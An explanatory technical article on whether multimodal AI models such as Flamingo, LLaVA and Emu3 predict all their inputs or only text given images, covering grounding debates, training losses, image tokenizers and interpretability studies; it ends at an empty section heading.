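# Are multimodal models, like text-only models, generic predictors of their inputs?

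## What the claim says and what its terms mean

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing so that, given the start of a passage, it assigns high probability to the words that came next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Many newer models are multimodal, meaning that they take images, video or sound as well as text. Some produce these too. Developers often train multimodal models in much the same way, so an old dispute about text-only models now extends to them. Some people hold that a text-only model captures the statistics of its training text and has no other connection to the world. If they are right, adding pictures may change only which statistics the model captures.

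### Shanahan's argument

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024, sets out a careful version of the sceptical view. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a language model will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". On Shanahan's account, the prompt really asks which words are most likely to follow that string, given the statistics of human writing. The same operation completes "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". It takes no account of whether a completion is true of the real world or, like this one, only in Tolkien's novels.

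A vision-language model combines a language model with an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, and developers train the combination on pairs of images and texts. The model then predicts how a sequence of words will continue, given an image. Shanahan thought that in most systems of the time, the image could not serve as a piece of external reality that makes the system's statements true or false. Those systems rely on frozen models, whose internal settings no longer change. In such a system, he argues, the relation between the image and the words is only a correlation, whereas the relation between the world and the words people use about it is causal. In his example, the system is given a picture of a dog and outputs "This is a picture of a dog", but its words may depend on some other feature that tends to accompany dogs, such as a kennel. A user therefore can't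 infer from the output that a picture shows a dog, since it may show only a kennel.

One objection is that a dog in front of a camera does cause the word "dog", since the dog causes a pattern of pixels, the pixels cause activity in the network, and the activity causes the word. Shanahan partly answers this in a footnote. He grants that the model's computations have causal structure, but says this is not the same as a causal relation between words and the things we take them to be about. He does not say what would make the difference. One possible answer, based on the kennel example, is that the chain of causes may start from the wrong object. People make that mistake too, at dusk or at a distance, but they can also walk over, look, and speak differently next time.

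So the argument seems to depend less on causation than on correction, and the exception Shanahan allows fits that reading. He imagines a system that generates statements about an image, checks them against the image (perhaps by asking a human), and then fine-tunes, or further trains, its language model to stop making the false ones. It would be less problematic to say that such a system has beliefs. He does not make the same exception for fine-tuning on human approval, which he says still produces a model of how words are distributed, slightly skewed towards words that raters like. He adds that whether the kennel worry applies to a given system depends on how that system works, and researchers have since tested it with altered pictures.

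Some readers concluded from all this that a chatbot is "just" a next-word predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs, a position Shanahan (2024) disowned in *Still “Talking About Large Language Models”*. He had written that many tasks demanding intelligence can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and says "cast as" would have been better. His concern is with how we use words like "belief", which he thinks apply primarily to creatures that find things out and act differently afterwards. A simple chatbot cannot go and see whether a pot is full. He ranks systems from the bare model through the chatbot to models that take images, models that can retrieve web pages or run code, and finally robots. He thinks "belief" needs less caution at each step, including the addition of image input.

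### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A token is one unit of the sequence that a model processes, such as a word, a part of a word like "-ing", a punctuation mark or, in some multimodal models, a code for a patch of an image. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how models are trained by next-token prediction. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and uses the vectors so far to estimate a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure compares that estimate with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable in that context.

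Estimates for single tokens add up to a model of whole sequences because of the chain rule of probability:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The rule is an identity, so it holds for any probability distribution over sequences, including sequences of words, image codes or musical notes. So if we know only that a model predicts the next token, we know how it breaks up the problem but very little about what it has learned.

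Take the sentence "A dog sleeps." as four tokens, with made-up probabilities. The right-hand columns suppose that the model also receives a photograph.

| Token | Probability from text alone | −ln p | Probability with the photograph | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| dog | 0.125 | 2.079 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| sleeps | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| . | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.25 | 1.386 |

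From text alone, the product of the four probabilities is 1/256. The cross-entropy loss, which training reduces, is the average of their negative logarithms, here 1.386. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, e^1.386 = 4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. With the photograph, the product rises to 1/64, the loss falls to 1.040, and the perplexity falls to about 2.83.

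The improvement comes entirely from the word "dog", and it would be just as large if the model had raised that word's probability because of a kennel in the picture. As long as dogs and kennels appear together in the training pictures, the loss is the same whichever one the model relies on.

### Joint and conditional models

The photograph in the example helped the model predict words, but at no point did the model have to predict the photograph. *Relational Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for such a vision-language model, with x for the image, q for the question and y for the answer:

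p(y | x, q) = p(y₁ | x, q) × p(y₂ | y₁, x, q) × …

A model that predicts text from an image and earlier text is a conditional model, which means it models one part of the data given another. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) describes how such a model works. An encoder processes the image, a fusion module combines the result with the text, and the language model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again, predicting only text at each step.

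A joint model covers all the parts together. For an image x and its text y, p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x). The conditional model lacks the factor p(x), which is how probable the image is. The conditional model can be derived from the joint one, but not the other way round. The Emu3 family is an example of joint modeling, and *Orca* (2026) cites it as bringing all modalities under next-token prediction.

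"Predicts its inputs" is a fair description of a text-only model, because the model predicts each token and then uses it as context for the next prediction. It also fits a joint model, which does this with both text and image tokens. A conditional model uses the image only as context, so it can describe photographs very well without having any estimate of which photographs are likely. Shanahan describes multimodal models both ways within a few lines, referring to words that continue "in the context of a given image" and to a "joint distribution of text and images". This inconsistency doesn't undermine his argument, since a correlation between given images and predicted words is still a correlation. But it does matter for the claim that multimodal models predict their inputs, which is not true of all of them.

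"Multimodal models work the same way" can also mean three things. It can mean that they have the same architecture as text-only models, which is largely true. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, almost all large pre-trained models use the Transformer, a network design whose attention mechanism relates the elements of a sequence to one another. It can mean that they have the same training objective, which is not true of all Transformers, since developers train some vision-language models to judge whether an image and a caption belong together rather than to predict the next token. Or it can mean that their outputs relate to the world in the same way. Sharing an architecture and an objective doesn't guarantee this, because the models can still differ in their data and in what happens to their outputs afterwards.

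### Grounding

The relation between symbols and the world is usually called "grounding", and much of the discussion goes back to Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have meaning for the system itself, and not only for the people who read them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more characters. Connecting a camera is not enough, he argued, because the hard part is to pick out from the camera's signal the objects that the symbols refer to. The philosopher John Searle had taken a harsher view, holding that cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) recounts. Harnad proposed a solution in which a system would form analogue copies of the shapes that horses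 cast on its sensors, filter them down to the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to the result. He expected neural networks to learn those features, and an image encoder does something similar. His target was systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, but *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the same worry to text as such.

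*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) applies the worry to language models, arguing that a system trained on form alone cannot learn meaning. Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks or bytes, and meaning as a relation between a form and something outside language, in particular what the speaker intends to communicate. They argue that form alone doesn't provide a sufficient signal about that relation. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages and starts to answer in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other castaway asks for comments on her coconut catapult, or for a weapon against a bear, it cannot answer sensibly, because it has never connected words like "coconut" or "rope" with the things they refer to. Coelho Mollo and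 Millière observed in 2023 that language models often gave plausible replies to questions of this sort, which counts against the prediction. The argument about meaning can hold without the prediction, but it then has no test. The argument is also narrower than people sometimes suppose. Bender and Koller imagine a model that trains on English text and on unlabelled photographs with no link between the two, and judge it unfair to ask that model how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Where the data do link form to something else, they allow that a model could conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. Captioned images may be data of this kind.

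Referential grounding is the relation by which a word or an internal state is about a particular thing in the world. The word "Paris" refers to the city, and arguably a map of Paris does too. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of "grounding" and argue that this is the relevant one when people ask whether a model's outputs have meaning apart from a reader's interpretation. They do not claim that a model with grounded states understands anything. They also argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding, using a theory in which a system's training history can determine what its states refer to.

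Sensorimotor grounding connects words to perception and bodily action. The concept "football" is grounded in this way if it is tied to representations of kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of a struck ball. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this ties one representation to another inside the same system, without explaining how either connects to footballs. For example, a model could link "dog" firmly to a visual feature that tracks kennels rather than dogs. The connection may still be useful. Sean Trott, in *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, argues that a second source of information makes a representation more stable, because one source can fill in where the other fails. But he calls the grounding of vision-language models very narrow, because it comes from vision alone and most of these models passively associate text with images instead of exploring anything.

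### What accurate prediction can require

Some people accept that a model "only predicts" but deny that training it to predict limits what it can represent. Suppose each line of a web page lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer can choose the primes and multiply them, but a model has to factor the product to predict what comes next. Similarly, if the record of a chess game begins with the result, a win for White, a model needs some grasp of which moves win to predict the moves well. In the results section of a scientific paper, the next number depends on what an instrument registered. To predict such text accurately, a model may have to represent the process that produced it, which can be harder than producing the text. A model that predicts the next frame in a film of a falling cup also does better if it represents the fall.

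Shanahan considers a version of this reply, according to which training might produce internal mechanisms that deserve descriptions such as "knowledge" or "belief" if those mechanisms are the best way to predict. He answers that the bare model, whatever its mechanisms, has no access to an external reality to check its words against. But he accepts that a model encodes knowledge, including everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia contains. His answer conflicts with the reply less than it first appears to, because the reply is about what a model represents and his answer is about whether the model can check its words against reality.

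The reply has its own weakness, because it shows which abilities would lower the loss but not which ones a model learns in training. Nobody expects a language model to learn to factor 300-digit numbers from web pages, however much that would lower its loss. A model of limited size, with limited training, can learn simpler regularities and get most of the benefit. Trott describes a likely example from a benchmark named What'sUp, which showed models pictures of, say, a mug under a table and offered four captions that differed only in the spatial relation. The best model chose correctly 47.8% of the time, where guessing gives 25% and people scored 100%. On a similar task about colours, the models made no errors. The benchmark's creators point out that spatial prepositions are very rare in training captions (about 0.2%), and they suspect that a model can match pictures with captions well while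 ignoring where objects are. The models tested were small, with under a billion parameters, and Trott warns against extrapolating to current ones.

In a conditional model, which image features are worth representing depends largely on the captions. If no caption in the training data depends on the difference between a dog and an empty kennel, confusing them doesn't increase the model's loss. A joint model's loss also includes errors on the image tokens, but each token showing the grass around the kennel has the same weight as each token showing the dog.

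## Flamingo and LLaVA, which read images but predict only text

Most open vision-language models follow one of two designs. DeepMind introduced the first in April 2022 with Flamingo, which adds layers to a language model that bring in information from an image. A year later, a group from Wisconsin, Microsoft and Columbia introduced LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), which turns the image into vectors and places them in the same sequence as the word vectors. LLaVA made this design popular, but *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill et al., 2026) traces the idea of joining a finished language model to an image encoder through a small trained module back to 2021. Both Flamingo and LLaVA start with a language model already trained on text, and both produce only text.

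### A picture in LLaVA

In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues showed LLaVA a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a car in a city street and asked, "What is unusual about this image?" LLaVA's image encoder, which comes from OpenAI's CLIP (2021), first cuts the picture into square patches 14 pixels wide, so a 224 × 224 pixel picture gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. The encoder, itself a Transformer, returns one vector for each patch, and each vector also reflects the rest of the picture.

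The language model can't use these vectors directly, because they come from a different network and differ in length from its word vectors. A projector converts them. In LLaVA, the projector is a single matrix W, which multiplies each patch vector z to give h = Wz, a vector of the right length. The language model, Vicuna, then receives the image and question vectors in one sequence, and the same attention layers process all of them. Each new token in the answer can draw on any image vector just as it can on any earlier word. LLaVA answered that people don't typically iron on the back of a minivan. When asked in a new conversation what was happening in the same picture, it said the man was on top of a yellow SUV, holding a portable ladder.

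Developers often call the image vectors "visual tokens", but unlike word tokens, they don't come from a fixed vocabulary. LLaVA can assign a probability to every possible next word token because the vocabulary lists them all. It has no such list for image tokens, because the projector can output any vector.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages, keeping the encoder frozen in both. In the first, they adjusted only the matrix W, using 595,000 captioned images. In the second, they adjusted W and the language model, using 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning about images. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the answers for this second stage. It received several captions of each image and the coordinates of the main objects, and wrote as if it could see the picture. LLaVA therefore learned to predict from an image what a text-only model had inferred from a description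 of it. If the captions never mentioned the colour of a suitcase, GPT-4 could only guess it, so this stage did little to train LLaVA to represent that colour.

### The same picture in Flamingo

*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue et al., 2022) also starts from a frozen image encoder but keeps the encoder's output out of the text sequence. A module called the Perceiver Resampler condenses this output to 64 vectors, whatever the size of the picture. If Flamingo received the ironing photograph, the text sequence would contain only the question and a marker where the image belongs.

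Flamingo's language model gets information about the picture through cross-attention. In ordinary self-attention, each position has a query vector, which the network compares with the key vectors of the earlier positions. The better a key matches, the more of that position's value vector the network adds in. Cross-attention works the same way, except that the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image. Alayrac and colleagues inserted new cross-attention layers between the frozen layers of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with up to 70 billion parameters. When Flamingo generates the word after "ironing", these layers can add any information the 64 vectors contain about where the man is standing.

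A gate multiplies the output of each new layer by tanh(α), where α is a learned number that starts at 0. Since tanh(0) = 0, Flamingo makes the same predictions at the start of this training as the language model alone. The image begins to affect predictions only as training moves α away from 0.

The two designs also differ in whether the language model updates the image vectors. In LLaVA, every layer updates them along with the word vectors. *CASA* (2025) points out that cross-attention makes no lasting updates to the image vectors, so each layer starts from the same ones.

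LLaVA's design is now more common than Flamingo's. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes the usual template as an image encoder, a connector such as a projector, and a language model. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from 2025, and the slightly older PaliGemma 2 both have this kind of connector, according to *AdaLoop* (2026). So does Kimi K2.6, whose connector Lee and colleagues used as the starting point for their own. A minority of models still place fusion layers inside the language model, as Flamingo did, and *CASA* returns to cross-attention as a more efficient way to combine images with text.

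### Which tokens the loss covers

Write v for the image, q for the question and a₁, …, aₙ for the tokens of the answer. LLaVA's training minimises

L = −[log p(a₁ | v, q) + log p(a₂ | v, q, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | v, q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)]

Every term is the probability of an answer token. The image and the question appear only as conditions, to the right of the bar. Flamingo's loss covers more of the text because Alayrac and colleagues trained it largely on web pages and captions and scored its predictions of all the words in them.

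| Part of the training sequence | Counts in LLaVA's loss | Counts in Flamingo's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Image | No | No |
| User's question | No | Flamingo's training data has no separate questions |
| Answer, caption or web page text | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a web page consists of some text t₁, then an image v, then more text t₂. The chain rule gives the probability of the whole page as p(t₁) × p(v | t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁, v). Flamingo's loss includes the first and third factors but omits the second, which a model such as Emu3 does learn.

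Training can still change how these systems represent the image. Errors in the predicted text are used to adjust LLaVA's projector and Flamingo's cross-attention layers, which learn to pass on whatever image information helps predict the text. LLaVA can output a sentence that calls the ironing scene unusual, because that sentence is probable given the image and the question, but it has no way to compute that this photograph is rarer than one of a man ironing at home.

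Flamingo and LLaVA are therefore conditional models and don't predict all their inputs. LLaVA's visual training doesn't even teach it to predict the question. Shanahan's phrase "joint distribution of text and images" is also wrong for Flamingo, one of his two examples of a vision-language model. Flamingo models the distribution of text given images.

### How the image encoder learns

The encoder is trained before it is connected to the language model. CLIP's training is contrastive, meaning that it learns to tell matching image-text pairs from mismatched ones. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text, each of which turns its input into a single vector. The images and texts in a batch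 of N pairs can be combined in N × N ways, of which only N are real pairs. Training raises the similarity of the two vectors in the real pairs and lowers it in the others.

If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and text j, multiplied by a learned scale, the loss for image i is

−log [exp(sᵢᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢₙ))]

with n = N. This is a cross-entropy loss, like the loss for next-token prediction, but the options are the texts in the batch instead of the tokens in a vocabulary. CLIP computes the same loss in the other direction, from each text to the images, and averages the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so for each image the system had to pick out one text from 32,768. At no point does it generate a word or a pixel.

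An ideal system trained to match images with texts would learn how much more probable a text is given the image than it is in general, which is the ratio p(text | image) / p(text). A caption like "a photo" fits almost any picture, so its ratio is usually close to 1. The ratio doesn't measure how probable the image itself is, so the encoder's training doesn't supply p(image), the factor that the later loss leaves out.

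Radford and colleagues had first trained a Transformer to predict captions word by word. It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler system that predicted which words were in the caption but not their order. Switching the simpler system to the contrastive objective made it four times as efficient.

Caption prediction has since returned as a way to train image encoders. In *Let ViT Speak*, Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder from scratch by having it predict only the caption, given the image, and then discarded the parts that handle text. They also compared encoders by attaching each to a language model and measuring perplexity, which tended to be lower for encoders trained to generate than for contrastive ones. An early version of their network packed the information needed for the caption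 into a few positions and lost detail about what was where in the picture, until they added a gate to the attention layers. One would expect this weakness from a loss on text alone. One encoder they discuss, AIMv2, was also trained to generate patches of the image. A vision-language model built on AIMv2 would therefore contain a part that was trained to predict images, even if the whole model's loss covered only text.

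### What a frozen language model does with image vectors

Before LLaVA's first training stage, its language model had processed only text, yet training a single matrix, the projector, was enough for it to start captioning pictures. This may work because the projector translates image patches into something close to words.

An early study, *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, found evidence against this. Shukor and Cord (2024) passed images, video, sound and text through frozen language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They compared the internal vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Image and text vectors had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.15 in the main stream of information that runs through the layers, and they stayed in separate regions throughout.

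However, both kinds of input seemed to depend on much the same weights. Shukor and Cord selected the most important weights for each dataset, then measured the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of weights in both by the number in either. For a set of questions about images, the overlap was 0.69 with another such set, 0.67 with sound recordings and 0.65 with plain captions. These values are not very informative on their own, because Shukor and Cord kept either 50% or 70% of the weights, and two random selections of 70% would already overlap by 0.54. Their measure of importance also includes the size of the weight, which is the same for every input and so raises the overlap. The better evidence is that the overlap hardly falls when the second dataset contains no images. Shukor and Cord concluded that language models can process images mainly because of their architecture,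 in which each layer makes a small adjustment to whatever vector it receives.

Later work found more resemblance between image vectors and language. Earlier methods had compared image vectors with single entries in the model's vocabulary. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) instead compared them with the vectors the network produces for words in context, using about 3 million captions. For a patch showing part of a building, the closest match was "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories. Across 15 models, this method gave a fitting description for 68% of image vectors, compared with 32% and 24% for the two older methods. GPT-5 judged the fit, and its judgments agreed substantially with people's. Most vectors had a fitting description even when the encoder was DINOv2, which was trained on images without text, although models with that encoder wrote worse captions.

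These findings are compatible with Shukor and Cord's, because the closest word to an image vector can be the right one without being very close. Krojer and colleagues also found that image vectors entering the first layer most resemble word vectors from the middle layers, often the 8th to the 16th. The projector seems to produce something like a word the network has already interpreted in context, so comparing image vectors with raw vocabulary entries would miss this resemblance.

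Lee and colleagues tried the approach on a much larger model. They connected the encoder of Kimi K2.6 to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, and trained only a projector with about 50 million parameters. They trained it first with a loss on answer tokens, then by rewarding correct solutions to maths problems given as images. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images, the system scored 56.8%, compared with 42.3% without the images and 12.2% for guessing. Images added just 1.8 points on average when a question required comparing several of them, and Lee and colleagues had trained the projector only on single images.

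Inside GLM-5.2, the separation that Shukor and Cord had seen between image and text vectors disappeared over the course of the layers. The average image vector and the average text vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.02 when they entered the model, 0.46 by the 12th layer and 0.91 by the 77th. Lee and colleagues also asked where the concepts come from. In a picture of a dog on grass, a standard method that scores each layer against the output vocabulary found "dog" at the dog's patches only in the middle layers, as if the language model had worked it out. A second method, which accounts for what the remaining layers will do to a vector, found it there much earlier. A simple classifier could already separate objects from background using the projector's output, and all the layers of GLM-5.2 together improved on it only slightly. Lee and colleagues concluded that the encoder and projector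 supply the concept and that the language model translates it into its own vocabulary. In this picture, at least, "dog" is found at the patches that show the dog and "grass" at the grass around it. That bears on Shanahan's worry about the dog and the kennel, but a picture of a kennel with no dog would test it more directly.

### Closed models

All these internal studies used open models. Shukor and Cord leave open whether their findings extend to proprietary models, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements on a model whose weights they can't inspect. Behaviour alone doesn't show what a closed model's training loss covers. For example, Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Luna to solve maths problems from images, which either a conditional or a joint model could do. Even a chatbot that produces pictures may pass a written description to a separate image generator. To classify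 a closed model, we would need its developer to disclose whether the training loss included the images, and calling a model "natively multimodal" doesn't disclose that.

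## Emu3, which predicts text, images and video as one sequence

Emu3 comes closer than Flamingo or LLaVA to being a generic predictor of its inputs, because its training loss covers images and video as well as text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Emu3*, 2024) trained it from scratch, without a pretrained language model or CLIP encoder. They converted every picture into a series of codes, placed these in the same sequence as the words, and trained one Transformer to predict whatever came next. A version of their work appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Multimodal learning with next-token prediction for large multimodal models*.

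### From a photograph to a sequence

Emu3 receives the photograph of the man ironing on the back of a car as a sequence of codes. A visual tokenizer, a separate network that Wang and colleagues trained beforehand, produces these codes. At 512 × 512 pixels, the tokenizer's encoder computes a vector for each block of 8 × 8 pixels, which gives a grid of 64 × 64 vectors. The tokenizer then replaces each vector with the number of the nearest entry in a codebook, a list of 32,768 vectors, so the photograph becomes 4,096 codes. In a video at the same resolution, four successive frames share one grid, so together they also take 4,096 codes. A decoder turns codes back into pixels.

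Emu3 adds the codes to its vocabulary as 32,768 extra tokens, alongside about 152,000 text tokens. The codebook gives Emu3 the fixed list of image tokens that LLaVA lacks. Otherwise, the 8-billion-parameter model has nearly the same design as the text-only Llama 2.

A training example looks like a short document. It starts with the caption, followed by a marker that opens the image and a note of its resolution in ordinary text. Then come the codes, row by row, with a marker at the end of each row, and finally a marker that closes the image. In part of the data the caption comes after the image, so that the model also learns to describe pictures. With y for the caption and c for the codes, the two orders correspond to

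p(y, c) = p(y) × p(c | y) = p(c) × p(y | c)

Unlike LLaVA, the pretrained Emu3 can therefore in principle estimate p(c), the probability of the image. But for the ironing photograph, the estimate might depend as much on the texture of the street as on the ironing.

Emu3's training loss counts an error on an image code half as much as an error on a text token. Wang and colleagues chose this weight to stop images from dominating, but images still influence the loss far more than captions do. With a 100-token caption, an image's 4,096 codes count as much as 2,048 text tokens, or about 95% of the total. The weighting doesn't change what an ideal predictor would output, because the loss at each position is still lowest when the probabilities there are right. But a model of limited size can't predict everything perfectly, and the weighting affects how its errors are divided between text and images.

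Emu3 produces a picture by continuing a caption with codes, one at a time, which the decoder then turns into pixels. Video works the same way but takes many more codes. Five seconds at 24 frames per second is 120 frames, or 30 grids. At this resolution, that is about 123,000 codes, which just fits into the model's window of 131,072 tokens.

### How well it does against specialised models

Wang and colleagues compared Emu3 with diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step. Three people judged the pictures for each of 100 prompts, and overall Emu3 scored higher than the diffusion model SDXL and about the same as DALL-E 3. On GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture matches its prompt, Emu3 scored 0.66 and SDXL 0.55, but GPT-4V had first expanded the short prompts for Emu3. On a benchmark of generated video, Emu3 scored lower than four of 13 diffusion models.

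The claim that Emu3 surpasses LLaVA-1.6, a later version of LLaVA, is only weakly supported. Emu3 scores about 62.1 and LLaVA-1.6 about 61.7 on average over the twelve benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used, and LLaVA-1.6 was ahead on eight of them. Emu3's higher average comes mainly from its scores on charts (68.6 against 54.8) and on reading text in images (687 against 532 out of 1,000). These results show that a model can learn to answer questions about images without a CLIP encoder, but not that it answers them better than a model with one.

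Moreover, these tests used two specialised versions of Emu3 that Wang and colleagues made after pretraining. For the version that answers questions, they continued training with the loss on image codes switched off, so it learned to predict text given an image, as LLaVA does. For the version that makes pictures, they kept only the loss on image codes. So Emu3 was trained to predict all its inputs during pretraining, but neither version was trained to do so afterwards.

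After further training on people's preferences between its outputs, the image-generating version of Emu3 produced pictures that human raters liked better. But its score on a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real photographs rose from 12.8 to 19.3 (lower is better). By that measure, training for human approval made the model worse at matching the distribution of photographs.

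### What the codes leave out

Each pixel has three 8-bit colour values, so the raw photograph takes 512 × 512 × 24 = 6,291,456 bits. Each of the 4,096 codes is one of 32,768 (2¹⁵) codebook entries and takes 15 bits, so together they take 61,440 bits, about 1% of the raw total. The raw figure exaggerates the loss, since neighbouring pixels are usually alike and a good compression program needs far fewer bits. Still, there are many more possible photographs than code sequences, so some different photographs must get the same codes. If two photographs differ only in one digit of a distant number plate and get the same codes, Emu3 cannot tell them apart.

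Unlike image tokens, text tokens convert back into exactly the original input. Emu3 therefore predicts the actual text it is given, but only a compressed version of the images.

Which details survive depends on how developers train the tokenizer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*, give the standard loss. With f for the encoder's vector and z for the nearest codebook entry, it is

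L = ‖sg(f) − z‖² + β‖f − sg(z)‖² + L_pixel + L_perceptual + L_adversarial

Here sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The first term therefore moves codebook entries towards the encoder's vectors, and the second, with weight β, keeps those vectors close to the entries. The pixel term penalises differences in colour between the original and the reconstruction. The perceptual term compares features that another network computes from the two pictures. The adversarial term comes from a network that is trained to distinguish reconstructions from originals, so it rewards reconstructions that look real. A decoder can lower this term by adding convincing texture that was not in the original. Wang and colleagues trained Emu3's tokenizer with losses of these kinds, none of which depends directly on the picture's caption.

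In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) measured the error that such compression introduces. They put 350 images through the tokenizers of Emu3 and its successor, Emu3.5. The Emu3.5 tokenizer uses one code for each block of 16 × 16 pixels and has a codebook of 131,072 entries. It turns a 512 × 512 image into 1,024 codes of 17 bits each, or 17,408 bits, less than a third of what Emu3 keeps. The average scores correspond to a typical error of roughly 12 steps on the 255-step colour scale for Emu3 and 16 for Emu3.5. The newer tokenizer did worst on medical images and documents, and Xu and colleagues name fine detail, particularly text, as its main weakness.

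The photograph was itself an incomplete record. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats a video as a partial and lossy observation of a changing world. Converting that observation into codes loses more information. The training collection also isn't a random sample of what cameras record. Wang and colleagues favoured images that a program rated as attractive, included some AI-generated ones, and removed video clips with very little or very fast motion. So p(c) describes how common a series of codes is in that collection rather than how common a scene is in the world.

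### Easy to predict, or faithful to the picture

A tokenizer that discards less does not necessarily lead to a better model. If it recorded all the camera noise, no model could predict its codes well. Discarding too much is also a problem, because a tokenizer that gave every picture the same codes would make prediction perfect but useless.

Li and colleagues tested less extreme cases. They extended text-only Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters with the codes of several tokenizers, each of which turned a 256 × 256 image into 256 codes. They then separately measured the losses on text, images, captions given images, and images given captions. They scored reconstructions by the distance between the statistics of original and reconstructed images, where lower is better. Training one tokenizer, UniTok, with an extra loss that linked its codes to language worsened this score from 1.86 to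 2.23, but models using those codes learned images and text together better. For another tokenizer, GigaTok, a different adversarial network improved the score from 0.81 to 0.51, but it didn't consistently improve the models, which got worse at answering questions about images.

The loss on image codes is also a poor way to compare tokenizers, because each has its own codebook. Guessing evenly among 1,024 codes gives a loss of 6.9, while guessing among 16,384 gives 9.7. A low loss can also reflect codes that are easy to predict as much as a model that has learned what the pictures show. Li and colleagues found that the loss on captions given images was a more consistent guide, since all the models predict captions in the same vocabulary. A lower caption loss also went along with better pictures and better answers. Their models and images were small, so the exact rankings may not carry over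 to larger systems.

### Later models

*Emu3.5* (2025) describes a successor with 34 billion parameters. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) trained it on about 13 trillion tokens, mostly still frames and transcripts from 63 million internet videos. The frames are nearly four seconds apart on average, so the model has to predict what a scene looks like after a gap, often with the help of what someone has said in between. BAAI then used reinforcement learning, and finally adapted the model to predict all the codes of an image in parallel instead of one at a time, which made image generation about 20 times faster. The adapted model still writes text one token at a time.

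NextFlow, another recent model, predicts an image scale by scale, from a coarse version to finer ones. This is still similar to Emu3's method, because the chain rule holds for any order in which a model predicts the parts of an image.

Developers have also changed what the codes represent. According to *Emu3.5*, its tokenizer learned partly from SigLIP, an encoder that, like CLIP, was trained to match images with texts. Xu and colleagues, however, describe the same tokenizer as trained only to reconstruct pixels. *LongCat-Next* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, starts from an encoder already trained to help answer questions about images. It assigns eight codes to each position in the image. The first approximates the encoder's vector, and each later code approximates the error that remains. The Meituan team reports that the model outperforms Qwen3-VL-A3B, a specialised vision-language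 model, on tests of visual understanding. If that result is right, turning images into codes needn't limit what a model can answer about them. But training on questions and answers has already influenced which visual details the codes preserve, so the model predicts something further from the pixels than Emu3 does.

Apertus 1.5, a Swiss family of open models that Xu and colleagues describe, uses the Emu3.5 tokenizer but learns to predict images during only part of its training. In the first stage, the model predicts text, image codes and audio codes. The images and recordings in this stage have no captions or transcripts. In later stages, it receives images with text and predicts only the text. Before releasing the models, the developers removed the part of the output layer that scores image and audio codes, since the models never generate them. The released models therefore predict text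 conditional on images, although they were first trained to predict images too.

A controlled study that Xu and colleagues summarise extended the text-only Llama 3.2 3B with image codes and varied the weight of the loss on those codes. During training on captioned images, giving image codes and text equal weight made the model far worse on nearly all groups of image-understanding benchmarks, and giving image codes no weight was the best single setting. However, an earlier stage of training on images without captions helped. After about 57 billion image tokens in that stage, accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.54 on one set of questions about photographs and from 0.67 to 0.71 on questions about documents. With the largest amounts of this training, the model got worse at text and at image questions that need background knowledge. So learning to predict images can improve a model's later answers about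 them, at least for a small model first trained on text, but predicting images and answering questions about them can also interfere when the model learns both at once.

### A single marker between image and text

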